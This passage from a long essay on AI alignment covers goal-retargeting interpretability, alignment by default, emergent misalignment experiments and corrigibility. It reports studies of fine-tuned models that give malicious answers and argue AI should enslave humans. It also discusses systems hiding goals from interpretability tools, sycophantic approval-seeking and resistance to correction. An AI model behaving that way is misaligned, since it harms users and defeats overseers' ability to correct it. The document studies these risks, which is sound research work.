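The vault system described earlier is an easy case for retargeting. Developers would find the predictor's variable for the diamond's location and have the search procedure pick the actions most likely to keep the diamond in the vault, instead of those whose predicted video looks best to people. Faking the picture would no longer help a thief. The developers built this search procedure themselves, so they know where its goal is specified. Nobody builds a search procedure into a language model, so if the model has one, it arose in training and somebody has to find it.

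The plan therefore assumes that some version of the natural abstraction hypothesis holds, so that the system has a concept of the target. It also assumes that the system has developed a general-purpose search process that looks for plans to reach whatever goal it receives. Wentworth takes the second assumption from an older argument about "mesa-optimization", that training can produce a system that searches for plans and judges them by its own standard.

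That standard can differ from what the developers rewarded. If the cheese in a maze was always in the top right corner during training, a network may have learned either to look for cheese or to go to that corner, and both would earn the same training score. Inner alignment is the problem of getting the intended goal into a system, and outer alignment is the problem of choosing a goal worth pursuing. Retargeting would remove the inner alignment problem because developers would set the goal by hand, but they would still have to choose the right goal. Wentworth still counts this as progress, since he thinks many rival proposals only move the hard part from one black box to another.

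He lists several complications. Step 1 will probably be more like writing a description in the system's internal language than picking a concept from a list. He guesses that "what the user intends" will be easier to write than "human values". Developers would probably have to retarget the search repeatedly during training, while it is still only partly formed, so that a system with a bad goal never develops very far. One commenter adds that such a system might learn to hide its goal from the tools, which is another reason to start early.

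Wentworth would not trust the method with a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be fatal. Retargeting changes the goal but leaves the search as strong as before, so a wide search would probably find even the rare flaws in the concept written in step 3. The plan needs a robust approximation of the target, which the weaker versions of the hypothesis don't guarantee.

### Does training produce a general search?

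Wentworth uses "general-purpose search" to mean any process that takes a goal from a broad range of goals and returns a plan for it. The process doesn't have to list plans and test them one by one. For example, someone planning a trip to the grocery store can find a free hour, pick a shop near where she will be then, and work out the route last, without ever comparing complete trips.

He argues that training favours such a process because it is compact. Suppose a planner takes 10,000 bits to describe and each goal takes another 20. A system that can pursue a thousand goals then needs 30,000 bits, whereas one with a separate 1,000-bit routine for each goal would need a million. A learner with a simplicity bias would strongly favour the planner. The planner can also call itself. For example, to get from Los Angeles to Seattle, it can first look for a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento. This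 is useful only if the planner accepts new goals, which is a reason to expect a search that divides up problems to be retargetable.

These figures are invented, and they leave out running time. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, raised the missing running time as a main objection in the thread under *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. A system that can do 10¹⁵ calculations cannot compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten, or a million, and then most of the work is coming up with those plans. Shah also thinks that retargetable search is a very specific claim about how intelligence works, and that it deserves a low probability until somebody finds good evidence for it.

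Changing a system's goal could achieve little if the part that proposes plans stays the same, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the quality of the system's plans, judged by the new goal, follows a bell curve. The best of ten plans is then on average about 1.5 standard deviations better than a typical one, and the best of a million about 4.9. If a system trained for the new goal would typically propose plans ten standard deviations better than the retargeted system's typical plan, the retargeted system would have to compare about 10²³ plans to match one of them.

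Researchers also have no agreed definition of search to test against. *Searching for Search* points out that the space of search algorithms is much larger than the usual examples suggest, and that researchers know very little about which algorithms neural networks learn.

### Estimates that serve any goal, and tables that serve one

Wentworth replied that Shah seemed to be picturing guess-and-check, and offered A*, an algorithm that finds the shortest route between two points, as a better model. For each place it could explore next, A* adds the distance travelled so far to an estimate of the distance remaining, then explores the place with the smallest total.

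Suppose a walker in a maze has explored 4 metres of a west corridor and 6 metres of an east corridor. The cheese is 10 metres in a straight line from where the walker stopped in the west corridor and 5 metres from where the walker stopped in the east one. A* adds the straight-line distance, its estimate of the remaining path, to the distance explored. The totals are 14 for west and 11 for east, so A* continues east. If somebody moves the cheese so that the straight-line distances become 3 and 12, the totals become 7 and 18, and A* continues west. The estimate works for the new goal without retraining because A* calculates it from the goal's position.

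The straight-line distance is the solution to an easier problem, in which the maze has no walls. Computer scientists call this trick relaxation. Walls can only make a route longer, so the estimate is never too high, and A* is still certain to find the shortest route. Relaxation also works outside mazes. Someone with little spare time can plan a meeting or a holiday by first looking for a free slot and ignoring every other constraint.

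Wentworth concludes that good estimates tend to depend much more on the environment than on the goal, partly because of natural abstractions. If distant parts of the world affect each other only through a few summary quantities, a planner can use those quantities as a shortcut for almost any goal. This connects his two assumptions, so evidence for shared concepts is also some evidence that a capable system's search can accept a new goal.

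The chess engine Stockfish is the standard counterexample. It searches through possible moves, but it also relies on fast rules for judging who is winning and on tables that give the results of endgames with few pieces left. If somebody wanted it to keep as many pawns as possible, whether or not it won, the search would still work, but the rules would judge positions by the wrong goal and somebody would have to recompute the tables from scratch. The commenter who raised this example expects most tasks to be like chess, with special tricks that multiply a system's speed. If so, a retargeted system would lose to rivals that kept their original goals.

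Another commenter answered that people worry most about general systems, and that a system that depends heavily on tricks for one task is not general. The first replied that humans are general too, yet find some goals far easier than others, and that an AI system would build specialised tools for tasks it does badly, as people do. It could easily train a tool on something measurable, such as chip yields. But if its goal were human values, it would have no such measure and would face the same alignment problem as its developers.

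How much this matters depends partly on how strong the competition is. If developers can retarget every powerful system, it may be acceptable for the systems to pursue good goals somewhat inefficiently. The first commenter was not reassured, because he expected the gap to be larger than a factor of ten, more like the gap between an outdated learning method and a modern one.

### Replacing only the outermost goal

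Shah distinguished two designs. In the first, the whole system is an A* search with a single built-in goal. Training would then likely fill it with shortcuts for that goal, as in Stockfish, and retargeting would work badly. In the second, search is a subroutine that receives subgoals from another component, so the difficult part of alignment would be in the component that chooses them.

Wentworth had the second design in mind. A search that calls itself receives many goals while solving one problem, such as "reach Sacramento" on the way to Seattle. Developers should replace only the goal of the "outermost call", which all the other goals serve. If that goal became "reach Denver", the system would stop looking for a route to Sacramento and work out new subgoals.

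Shah accepted that a trained system could have this structure, and saw no strong reason for retargeting to fail if it did. But he expected real systems to rely mostly on habits suited to their training, with search in a minor role. He also expected that someone with perfect access to an adult's brain could not easily retarget the person's search. Wentworth thought they basically could, because people take on unfamiliar tasks all the time, though the result would be a single-minded person quite unlike a normal human.

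A later critic weakens Wentworth's example by distinguishing short-term goals from ultimate ones. With enough neuroscience, it may be possible to make someone work on a mathematical conjecture for ten minutes, because people already pick up small problems without much reason. Making it their life's purpose is much harder, because their habits, principles and loyalties are spread across the whole mind and would soon reassert themselves. A search that accepts short-term goals therefore need not have a single place for the ultimate one. This is a serious objection because the plan needs to change the ultimate goal. Similarly, language models take on a new task whenever a user types one, but this is little evidence about whether one outermost goal governs everything they do.

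### A network that looks for cheese

The experiment closest to Wentworth's third step is in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), which studied a network of 3.5 million parameters that other researchers had trained to solve mazes by reaching a piece of cheese. In training, the cheese always lay within a five-by-five block of squares in the top right corner. When the cheese can lie anywhere, the network sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the corner.

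The team collected about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner separate at some point. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A simple statistical model that used three distances, such as the distance from the fork to the cheese, predicted the outcome correctly 82.4% of the time. The straight-line distance to the cheese affected the outcome even among mazes with the same walking distance. The network therefore seems more complicated than a search with one replaceable goal. It seems to have at least two goals, and how close the cheese looks affects which one it follows.

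About halfway through the network is a layer of 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that roughly maps onto the maze. In 11 channels, the team saw high values where the cheese was. To check whether the network used these channels, they replaced the channels' values in one maze with those from another. The network's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the two mazes, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place.

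Then they set one of the layer's 32,768 numbers to a large positive value. The network often walked to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure this, the team computed the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct steps along the direct path to each square. The average over the squares of 13-by-13 mazes was 0.647 with the single edit and 0.695 with edits to all 11 channels. At 0.647 per step, the network would follow a ten-step path without deviating only 1.3% of the time, though it can deviate and still arrive. Moving the actual cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must also track the cheese in ways the team did not find.

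This is impressive control from such a small change, but it is only partly what Wentworth wants. The edit probably gives the network a false belief about where the cheese is, without changing its goal of reaching the cheese. A more capable system could notice that this belief conflicts with everything else it sees, and correct it. The experiment also did not test whether the network compares routes before choosing one, so the network may not search at all.

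In 2024, researchers found clearer signs of look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero, one of the strongest chess-playing networks, which takes future moves into account when choosing its current one. This supports the claim that networks can learn something like search. But Leela learned to pursue only one goal, winning at chess, so its look-ahead is little evidence that anyone could give that search another goal.

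### Steering as a crude way to write a concept in

The maze team also used activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a fixed list of numbers to its activations while it runs. They made a "cheese vector" by running the network on a maze with cheese and again without it, and subtracting the second set of activations from the first. If h is the activation in that layer and v is the vector, the steered activation is

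h′ = h + αv,

where α sets the direction and strength.

In tests on 100 mazes, subtracting the cheese vector (α = −1) made the network much less likely to turn towards the cheese, but adding it (α = +1) made no difference. Adding a similar vector for the top right corner drew the network to the corner, but subtracting it did not push the network away. Subtracting the cheese vector and adding the corner vector at the same time produced both effects. If the vectors controlled how much the network valued each goal, adding and subtracting them should have opposite effects. Mini and colleagues found that subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, which suggests that this intervention also creates a false belief, in this case that the cheese is absent.

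Other researchers have steered language models by the same method, and the swap of soccer for rugby in Claude, described in the previous section, is similar. Steering is a crude version of Wentworth's third step because it adds a concept to everything the model is computing, instead of placing it where the model stores its goal. The model may then simply mention the concept more often. To tell whether it has adopted the concept as a goal, researchers have to check whether its earlier choices also change to suit that goal.

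### Planning ahead in language models

Hanna and Ameisen (2026) ran that kind of check in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. They say a model plans only if an internal representation of a later word causes the model both to produce that word (forward planning) and to choose earlier words that lead up to it (backward planning). Being able to read the later word from the activations isn't enough, since a model counting 0, 2, 4, 6 has predictable later outputs without needing a plan.

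Their starting point was a 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku by Lindsey and colleagues. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with a line ending in "starving rabbit". When the researchers changed the model's representation of "rabbit", both the final word and the words leading up to it changed.

Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same behaviour in five open Qwen-3 models, which range from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In the simplest test, the model had to continue a sentence like "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an", because the next word is "accountant". Only the largest model produced "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it, while the smallest always produced "a". Inside the larger models, the researchers found features for "accountant" that were active before the model produced the article. Switching these features off made the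 models worse at producing "an". In cases where a model had failed, multiplying the features by five drastically improved its accuracy on "an", even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models.

Planning over a longer distance was much weaker. The team gave the models 985 first lines of couplets, and the largest model found an exact rhyme about 60% of the time. Steering it at the end of the first line towards a different rhyme succeeded about 40% of the time, so a representation formed early influenced the last word. But the new second line led up to the new rhyme no better than the original had, so the models had mostly planned the rhyme in advance without choosing the words before it to fit.

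In another test, steering on the "accountant" features often made models say "accountant", but seldom made them choose the right article before it. This is a small example of a model producing a concept without working towards it. In experiments with simple stories, larger models more often adapted a whole phrase, such as "in the night", to fit the word researchers steered them towards. But few outputs contained the word, made sense and also adapted the context, and the effect depended on steering strength.

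Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the models have no single planning mechanism and learn to plan for some kinds of tasks but not others, depending on how common each task is and how much it matters in training. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion by comparing the information researchers can read from a model with the information the model uses. A model can contain information suited to planning without any identifiable place from which that information controls the output. Whether such a place forms depends on the model's size and architecture.

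This is discouraging for retargeting, since the plan needs one general process and these experiments found several narrow ones. But the models are small by 2026 standards, and the experiments tested only planning that happens silently within a few words. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning, in which a model's earlier choices affect the situations it faces later, may put more pressure on it to plan. Developers of leading systems now use reinforcement learning heavily, and those systems also plan at length in written reasoning. A general search might exist there, spread over many steps of text, but nobody has yet shown where its top-level goal would be.

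### What remains if an assumption fails

| | The system has a usable concept of the target | It has no usable concept of the target |
|---|---|---|
| **It has a general, retargetable search** | The plan works as written. People still have to choose the target, and the concept has to hold up under the full strength of the search. | People can find the search but have nothing faithful to write into it. They can still use their knowledge of it to detect a bad goal, restart training or limit how far the system plans. |
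| **It has no such search** | There is no single goal to replace. People can still use the concept for monitoring and steering, and can point to it in any planner that they build themselves. | Nothing of the plan remains, and developers have to rely on controlling behaviour. |

In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth says that if an assumption fails, other alignment schemes would suffer too, and the system might not be very dangerous. The second point is plausible for search. If dangerous intelligence requires retargetable search, a system without it is not dangerous in that way. But the point does not extend to concepts. A system with powerful search and concepts unlike ours, in the top right cell, could be extremely dangerous, and it would be the system that people are least able to fix. Shah also rejects the claim that dangerous intelligence requires retargetable search,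 since he expects systems worth worrying about to work mostly without search.

The available evidence fits the bottom left cell best. Probes find human categories inside language models fairly often, whereas the planning found so far is narrow and depends on the task. If that pattern continued in much larger systems, proving the natural abstraction hypothesis would not be enough to make retargeting work in its original form. A proof would still help developers who build the search separately, as in the vault. One commenter on Wentworth's post favours this route, in which programmers give the system a learned model of the world and an explicit planner, then set by hand how much the planner values each concept. The programmers would still have to decide which concepts to value and how much, work out how to extend those concepts to strange cases, and keep the system safe until it has learned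 them.

A disproof would have a larger effect, because it would rule out both forms of the plan however the search turned out to work.

### When the tools only half work

Shah's other objection was that mediocre interpretability does almost nothing for retargeting. He compared retargeting with debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a human judges who is right. Even if the debaters could make credible claims only about whether particular neurons are active, one could still help the judge by pointing out that its opponent is thinking about making pathogens. Being able to read a handful of neurons would not, however, let anyone rewrite a system's goal.

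The difference is that retargeting needs every step to succeed, while debate can benefit from a tool that succeeds only once. If each of the three steps of retargeting succeeds 80% of the time, all three succeed about half the time, and a failure at any step leaves a capable system with a goal that nobody intended. A tool that exposes a dangerous thought only 10% of the time has a 96% chance of exposing it at least once in 30 independent debates. But the debates would not be fully independent, because a tool that cannot detect a certain concept will miss it in every debate. Shah acknowledged that, under some assumptions, weak interpretability adds nothing to safety in a debate either.

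Debate also needs shared concepts, because the judge has to understand what the neurons stand for. But it can work with the few concepts that match, whereas retargeting needs one particular concept to match very closely. Partial confirmation of the hypothesis, say for physical objects but not for values, would therefore help debate straight away, but would help retargeting only if people could describe a good target in terms of physical objects.

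Another commenter suggested a less demanding approach for developers who can detect a search and read its goal but cannot safely rewrite it. They could stop training as soon as a bad goal appears, change the training and start again. This is expensive, but a rough reading of the goal may be enough to notice that a network is heading for the corner instead of the cheese. However, a rough reading cannot distinguish the intended goal from a close imitation, so each restart favours systems whose goals merely appear correct when read with the tools.

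## Human values as a concept the model already has

Retargeting requires people to find the right concept inside a model and connect the model's goal to it by hand. If a strong enough form of the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, ordinary training might make that connection without anyone looking inside the model. Wentworth explored this possibility in *Alignment By Default* (2020), which asks what happens if developers train ever larger networks and keep whatever seems to work. He gave this path about a 10% chance of producing an aligned system.

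The essay describes a hypothetical network that first learns to predict a large amount of data, then learns from a smaller amount of data about what people want. Developers still train language models in roughly this way, first to predict text and then on examples and ratings of good answers.

### How training might find values without help

Wentworth's essay starts from a simulation that tracks every molecule of some people. The simulation must contain their values, but nobody could easily point to them, which is the pointers problem again. Real networks have to summarise, and some of their summaries are easy to point to. For example, a network trained only to produce realistic pictures learned a simple internal signal for trees. Trees, like human values, are the product of a long and haphazard evolution, so a messy origin does not rule out a simple concept. Wentworth suggests that people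 have values in roughly the way trees have branching patterns. The information that makes up the concept of a human separates into parts, and values are one of them.

In the second stage, developers train the system on data about what people want, which is always a flawed stand-in for human values. A system that already has a concept of human values can score well by using it, because the concept fits the data fairly closely and takes almost no further learning to adopt. If the system uses real human values as an approximation of the flawed data, it pursues something better than what the developers rewarded, and people can use it to help design its successors.

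One commenter questioned the tree example, arguing that the network must represent trees somehow to draw them, but that the signal researchers picked out might stand for "green thing". Wentworth accepted that the concept might be harder to point to than it looks. The doubt is stronger for values, because people can check a tree signal against pictures of trees but have no comparable set of pictures for values.

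### What the 70% was about

Wentworth estimated a 70% chance that a broad class of predictive systems would end up with a simple embedding of human values. Given such an embedding, he estimated a 10–20% chance that later training would end up using it. Multiplying these gives 7–14%, consistent with his overall short-term estimate of about 10%. He guessed half that for the long term.

Wentworth later clarified that his 70% was the probability that the natural abstraction hypothesis is true and that the inputs to human values, meaning the things people care about, are natural abstractions. By then he put that probability at 85% or more. He was much less sure that the values themselves are natural abstractions, which is the claim people often quote the 70% for, and he complained that nearly everyone he had talked to about the essay had missed the distinction. The misreading is understandable,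 because in the essay he attached the 70% to "a simple embedding of human values", though he did draw the distinction in the comments below it.

The 10–20% estimate is conditional on the system having a simple concept of values, not just simple concepts of the things people value, so multiplying it by the new 85% to get a more hopeful total would be a mistake.

### Values or approval

Wentworth expects the plan to fail mainly in the second stage. A system that predicts people well has a concept of what they value, but also concepts of what they say about values, probably a separate one for each large group. Since the training data consists of what people say and how they rate things, these concepts fit it better than the concept of what they value does. When a commenter made this point, Wentworth replied that it was exactly why he thought alignment by default would probably fail even if the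 natural abstraction hypothesis held.

He hoped that noisy data might prevent this. The data has to be good enough for the system to find the concept of values, but too poor to show that "what raters approve of" fits slightly better. He warned that there may be no level of data quality that meets both conditions.

The simplicity-biased learner from earlier sections shows what the window depends on. Suppose values and approval differ in 1% of the training cases, and that a fraction *e* of the labels are random errors in recording what the raters approve of. In a case where the two concepts differ, the label favours approval with probability 1 − *e* and values with probability *e*. On average, each such case therefore shifts the odds towards approval by

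(1 − 2*e*) × log₂((1 − *e*)/*e*) bits.

If labeling errors are random, a label on which the correct concept and a wrong one disagree gives an average of about 2.5 bits of evidence for the correct concept when 10% of labels are wrong, and 0.12 bits when 40% are. Suppose the learner needs 20 bits to pick "what people value" out of a million concepts, and a typical wrong concept disagrees with it half the time. The learner would then need about 16 labels at the 10% error rate and about 340 at the 40% rate.

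| | 10% of labels wrong | 40% of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Labels needed to find the concept of values | 16 | 340 |
| Labels until approval overtakes it, if approval starts 1,000 bits behind | 39,000 | 850,000 |
| Labels until approval overtakes it, if approval starts 3 bits behind | 120 | 2,600 |

More noise delays both events by the same factor, about 22. This gives developers a wider window in absolute terms, but its upper end is still the same multiple of its lower end. That multiple depends on how much simpler the concept of values is than the concept of approval.

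This is bad for the plan, because a proof of the natural abstraction hypothesis would probably reduce the difference. Approval would then be a simple concept too, like the guard's belief in the vault example. That would make the bottom row more realistic than the middle one, and a company that collects a few thousand fairly accurate ratings would already have trained past the window. A system aimed at approval would tell people what they want to hear, and Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, whose experiments appear below, list such sycophancy among the known ways models generalise badly.

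Developers can also change the data. Labels from raters who later learned that a confident medical answer was wrong would help separate the two concepts, as the staged thefts do in the vault, but developers can collect such labels only where somebody eventually finds out the truth. The commenter who raised the problem also suggested finding the concepts of what people say about values and temporarily removing them while the system learns, though he did not expect this to work. Researchers have since proposed a related method, concept ablation during training, as a defence against a different problem, described below.

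Trial and error doesn't remove the problem either. If developers try many training methods and keep the systems that seem to behave well, the company as a whole is still selecting for approval. Wentworth considered this the most likely route to deception, and he stressed that the system need not intend to deceive anyone.

### The things people value and how they weigh them

Two neighbours can agree completely about what a motorcycle helmet law would do, including how many riders it would save and how many would resent it. They can also mean the same things by "death" and "freedom", yet one supports the law and the other opposes it. An AI system that shares their concepts could describe the disagreement accurately, but the neighbours would have no shared answer for it to adopt.

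Wentworth expects AI systems to share human concepts of the things people care about, such as trees, cars and other people, as opposed to quantum fields or random collections of atoms. But he notes that values differ far more between cultures than views about which things are trees do, and he regards this as the main kind of evidence against values being a natural abstraction.

He did offer a test that points the other way. A concept is probably natural if people can usually tell what someone means by it from a few examples, without a definition, and he thought human values obviously pass. Another commenter answered that people can feel they have grasped something that cannot exist. For instance, many people would say they know what a perfectly fair voting rule is, although Kenneth Arrow proved that no way of ranking three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions at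 once. "What humanity values" might also be an idea that everyone recognises but that refers to nothing definite. Wentworth agreed that people can form such ideas, but said that no real observation would support the existence of the impossible object.

If only the inputs to human values are shared, alignment by default seems much less likely than the 10% estimate. In the earlier illustration, specifying the weights of a thousand shared concepts, each to one part in a thousand, would take about 10,000 bits. Specifying approval would take perhaps 20, because it is already a single variable in any good model of people. The learner would then prefer approval from the start, and no amount of noise would lead it to prefer human values.

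This conclusion depends on the model having no variable for what people value, as distinct from what they praise. One reply to Yudkowsky held that a good predictor of people may need both. However, a variable that explains why someone skips the gym does not by itself represent how she would want a powerful system to treat her. Wentworth calls the form that values take the biggest gap in the theory. He does not think a function that scores each outcome captures them, and there is no generally accepted alternative, so researchers would not know what to look for inside a model.

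Shared inputs are still very useful to plans that collect the weights deliberately. One reviewer of the essay recast it as the claim that a system needs fewer labels to learn what people want from it if it has already learned about the world, because human values take less description in terms of people and promises than in terms of pixels. That seems right, and it doesn't require the system to discover the weights by itself.

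### Love, humour and changing one's mind

A commenter on the 2025 update to Wentworth's plan went beyond cultural differences, objecting that some concepts are natural only for minds built like ours. He named love, humour and probably consciousness. These belong near the far end of Yudkowsky's range, which runs from concepts about nature to concepts about the thinker.

The first part of the objection is weak for today's language models. A model that has read millions of jokes and the reactions to them can often tell which ones people will find funny, so it must have something close to the human category, even if it finds nothing funny itself. The second part is stronger. The commenter points out that people also revise their values as they learn and reflect, and that the direction of the revision depends on how human minds work, so two minds that agree about every existing joke could still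 disagree about future ones.

He thinks that to follow people through such changes, an AI system would need an indirect target, roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Yudkowsky calls this "coherent extrapolated volition". The commenter doubts that a system would learn this concept unless people taught it, and he can't see how anyone would aim a system at it even then. The opposite guess, mentioned earlier, is that any good model of people will include what a person would come to value after growing up.

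The two guesses conflict less than they seem to. Human writing describes many people who changed their minds over a week or a decade, so a model trained on it can probably predict that kind of change. But it has no record of anyone reflecting for a thousand years with perfect information. A system would have to extend its concept of human values from the first case to the second, and shared data cannot determine how.

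Building an AI system with a more human-like mind might help with this. But another commenter noted that doing so would only make the system more likely to have our concepts of value, and would not connect its goals to them.

### What bad code does to a language model

Some of the best evidence that language models have a general concept of good and bad was found by accident. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on about 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw but no other faults. Afterwards, the model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, and sometimes argued that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

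According to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not appear with secure code, or with the same kind of insecure code presented for an educational purpose. The second comparison is more informative because a security teacher and a saboteur can write identical code, so the model must have responded to something like the intention behind it.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect with bad advice about health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and other subjects. When asked for ten ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice began its list with bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. The effect also appeared in a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, so it does not depend on breaking safety training.

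The team then tried reinforcement learning, in which a model receives only a score for each answer. They rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for wrong answers in narrow subjects, and it too became broadly misaligned. A score contains far too little information to teach a model what malice is. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it.

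The training data fits both "give bad advice about cars and behave as before in everything else" and "be someone who gives people bad advice". The second description is shorter if the model already has a concept of such a person. Alignment by default relies on the same mechanism, in which a system fits narrow, imperfect data by adopting a broad human concept it already had. In this case, the concept is a harmful one.

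### The features behind it

To see what had changed inside the models, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, one of the tools whose disappointing results are described in the interpretability section. They trained it on activations from GPT-4o's original text-prediction data and compared its 2.1 million features before and after the bad training. They picked the 1,000 features whose activation had increased the most, tried steering the model with each, and kept the ten that had the strongest effect on misalignment.

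The strongest of the ten responds to toxic speech by morally dubious characters, and to jailbreaks that tell a model to play a character without rules. Increasing it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and reducing it made the misaligned models behave better. It also separated every misaligned model the team examined from every aligned one. Several of the other nine concern sarcasm. Some of the misaligned reasoning models named a character, such as a "bad boy persona", in their written reasoning.

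The team's explanation is that a model learns many characters, including villains, while it learns to predict text. Training on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it, so the model also shows more of their other behaviour.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis on four open models. After subtly harmful medical, legal or security training, the models gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions between 17% and 35% of the time, compared with at most 0.42% after harmless training on the same subjects. In an otherwise well-behaved Gemma 3 27B, the largest of the four, increasing a single feature for harmful jailbreak characters raised the rate to 62%. Reducing a feature in a misaligned Gemma 2 model lowered the rate to about 1%.

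They also steered each of three models with 50 random features, drawn from those that the training had shifted most. These averaged at most 0.2% misaligned answers, compared with 2–5% for the features chosen by meaning. The 2–5% average is low because only about a fifth of the chosen features worked at all, though a few worked very well. Unlike the labels in the DeepMind test, the chosen features did something useful that the researchers had not trained them to do.

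Training on one subject can improve or worsen a model's behaviour on others. GPT-4o returned almost to normal after about 120 examples of secure code, with 0.1% of its answers still misaligned. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5%. This could encourage developers who hope for alignment by default, since a little good data about one subject improved behaviour in all of them. But the concept is also easy to aim at the wrong target. In one experiment, a health dataset with 25% subtly wrong answers was enough to cause misalignment. The toxic character feature was already more active at 5%, before the team's tests showed any bad behaviour.

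### Is it a concept of good and bad?

Other results suggest that the concept is more complicated than "good against evil". Wang and colleagues' models trained on insecure code were more likely to talk about control and invading privacy, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice. The toxic character feature made GPT-4o recommend illegal acts without making it less accurate, whereas one of the sarcasm features did reduce its accuracy.

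In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute the idea that a model trained on bad data takes on an evil character. They took 822 prompts that a model could answer harmfully and used the model's activations from before the training to measure how far each prompt was from the bad data. The farther away a prompt was, the less harmful the model's answer after training. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship, compared with about −0.07 before the training. By contrast, instructing a model to play an evil character affected near and distant prompts alike.

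Their other experiments concern the form of the training data. A model trained on bad medical advice rewritten as code, with the content kept, was much less misaligned than one trained on the original advice. Across the datasets they rewrote, misalignment fell by about half on average. They also calculated the direction in activation space that separates a misaligned model's bad answers from its good ones. In one model, the directions for medical and financial advice had a cosine of 0.77, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated. The directions for medical advice and insecure code had a cosine of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice made it worse.

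So a model may have several separate notions of bad behaviour, each tied to the kind of conversation in which it occurs. The similarity between bad medical and bad financial advice still needs an explanation, and an obvious one is that both harm the person who asked. Li and colleagues' scores come from another language model, whose ratings correlated only moderately with human ones (0.6). Their result counts against a single mechanism behind all bad behaviour, but much less against a shared concept of harm that applies only in some kinds of conversation.

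Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found another weakness. They trained one model, Qwen2.5-14B, alternately on bad and good financial advice. About 40 good examples seemed to cure it, but the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and the quick cure largely disappeared once the lengths were matched. Wang and colleagues cured a different model, GPT-4o, using mostly different data, so their result may not have this problem, but their 120 examples need the same check.

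The most worrying evidence against alignment by default is that emergent misalignment also appears in models trained on unpopular aesthetic preferences, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. These preferences harm nobody, so if training on them makes a model malicious, the concept that the training strengthened may be closer to "what most people disapprove of" than to "what is bad for people". The disapproval concept is the rival that Wentworth expected to win. Disapproval and harm go together in most human writing, so training on that writing would have done little to teach the model to separate them.

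The sources of these features fit that reading too. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text that activated the features and mostly found stories about villains, domination and harmful powers. A concept learned from fictional villains will cover poisoners and tyrants very well, but it may barely cover harm that no storyteller would think of, or harm that sounds kind. Steering a model away from this concept keeps it from behaving like a villain, but does not make it weigh freedom against safety as a thoughtful person would.

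### Training a character on purpose

If models have concepts of characters, developers can choose one. They write a description of how the assistant should behave, such as being honest and curious, and train the model until it behaves that way without the description. Leading companies now do this, and *Open Character Training* (2025) published the first open-source version. The method uses Constitutional AI, in which a model corrects and judges answers using written principles, so people don't have to rate each one. It also uses dialogue in which the model reflects on its own character.

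*Open Character Training* reports training 11 characters, each described in ordinary words, into three open models. Because a model's description of itself is unreliable, the evaluation measured which traits the models favoured in their choices. The trained characters were more robust than those produced by instructions or steering. This is good evidence that a description in ordinary words can shape a model's general behaviour, and so that the model's concepts are close enough to ours for everyday use.

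The 2026 experiments show how easily bad training can undo such a character. Developers had trained an assistant character into all four of Vetter and colleagues' models, though not by this method. One pass through 5,400 subtly harmful examples weakened features for refusal, empathy and being an assistant, and left up to 35% of answers misaligned. OpenAI found a similar loss in its own models. In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, strengthening some of the weakened features brought misaligned models back into line. But weakening many of these features in the original model did little to make it misaligned. The good and bad characters therefore seem to be partly separate in the model, and developers may have to maintain the good one as well as suppress the bad one.

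Vetter and colleagues' last experiment is somewhat reassuring. Training models directly on villain stories from the web did not reliably make them misaligned, but training them on questions and answers that a language model wrote from those stories did. Stories about a villain seem to affect a model less than examples of a villain's answers. Other researchers are trying to intervene earlier in training, by removing harmful documents from the text that models first learn from or by adding examples of good behaviour partway through.

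These experiments test whether a character survives pressure, not whether the model and the people who wrote the character's description mean the same thing by it. When a model judges its own answers against the word "kind", it uses its own concept of kindness, and so does any other model that checks the result. If both concepts are really "what people would call kind", both models will approve a comforting lie to a patient who never learns the truth, and neither the training nor the checks will reveal the difference from what the writers meant.

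## Corrigibility as a target

A system that pursues a slightly wrong version of human values has a reason to resist people who try to correct it. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth therefore hopes for a target that "fails gracefully", meaning one with some degree of corrigibility. A corrigible system may have other faults, but it lets people fix them.

Most later work starts from the definition that Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) gave in *Corrigibility*. A corrigible system

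- tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off;
- does not try to manipulate or deceive them;
- tends to repair safety measures such as a shutdown button when they break, or at least reports the fault;
- preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, including in any new systems that it builds.

### A warehouse with an off switch

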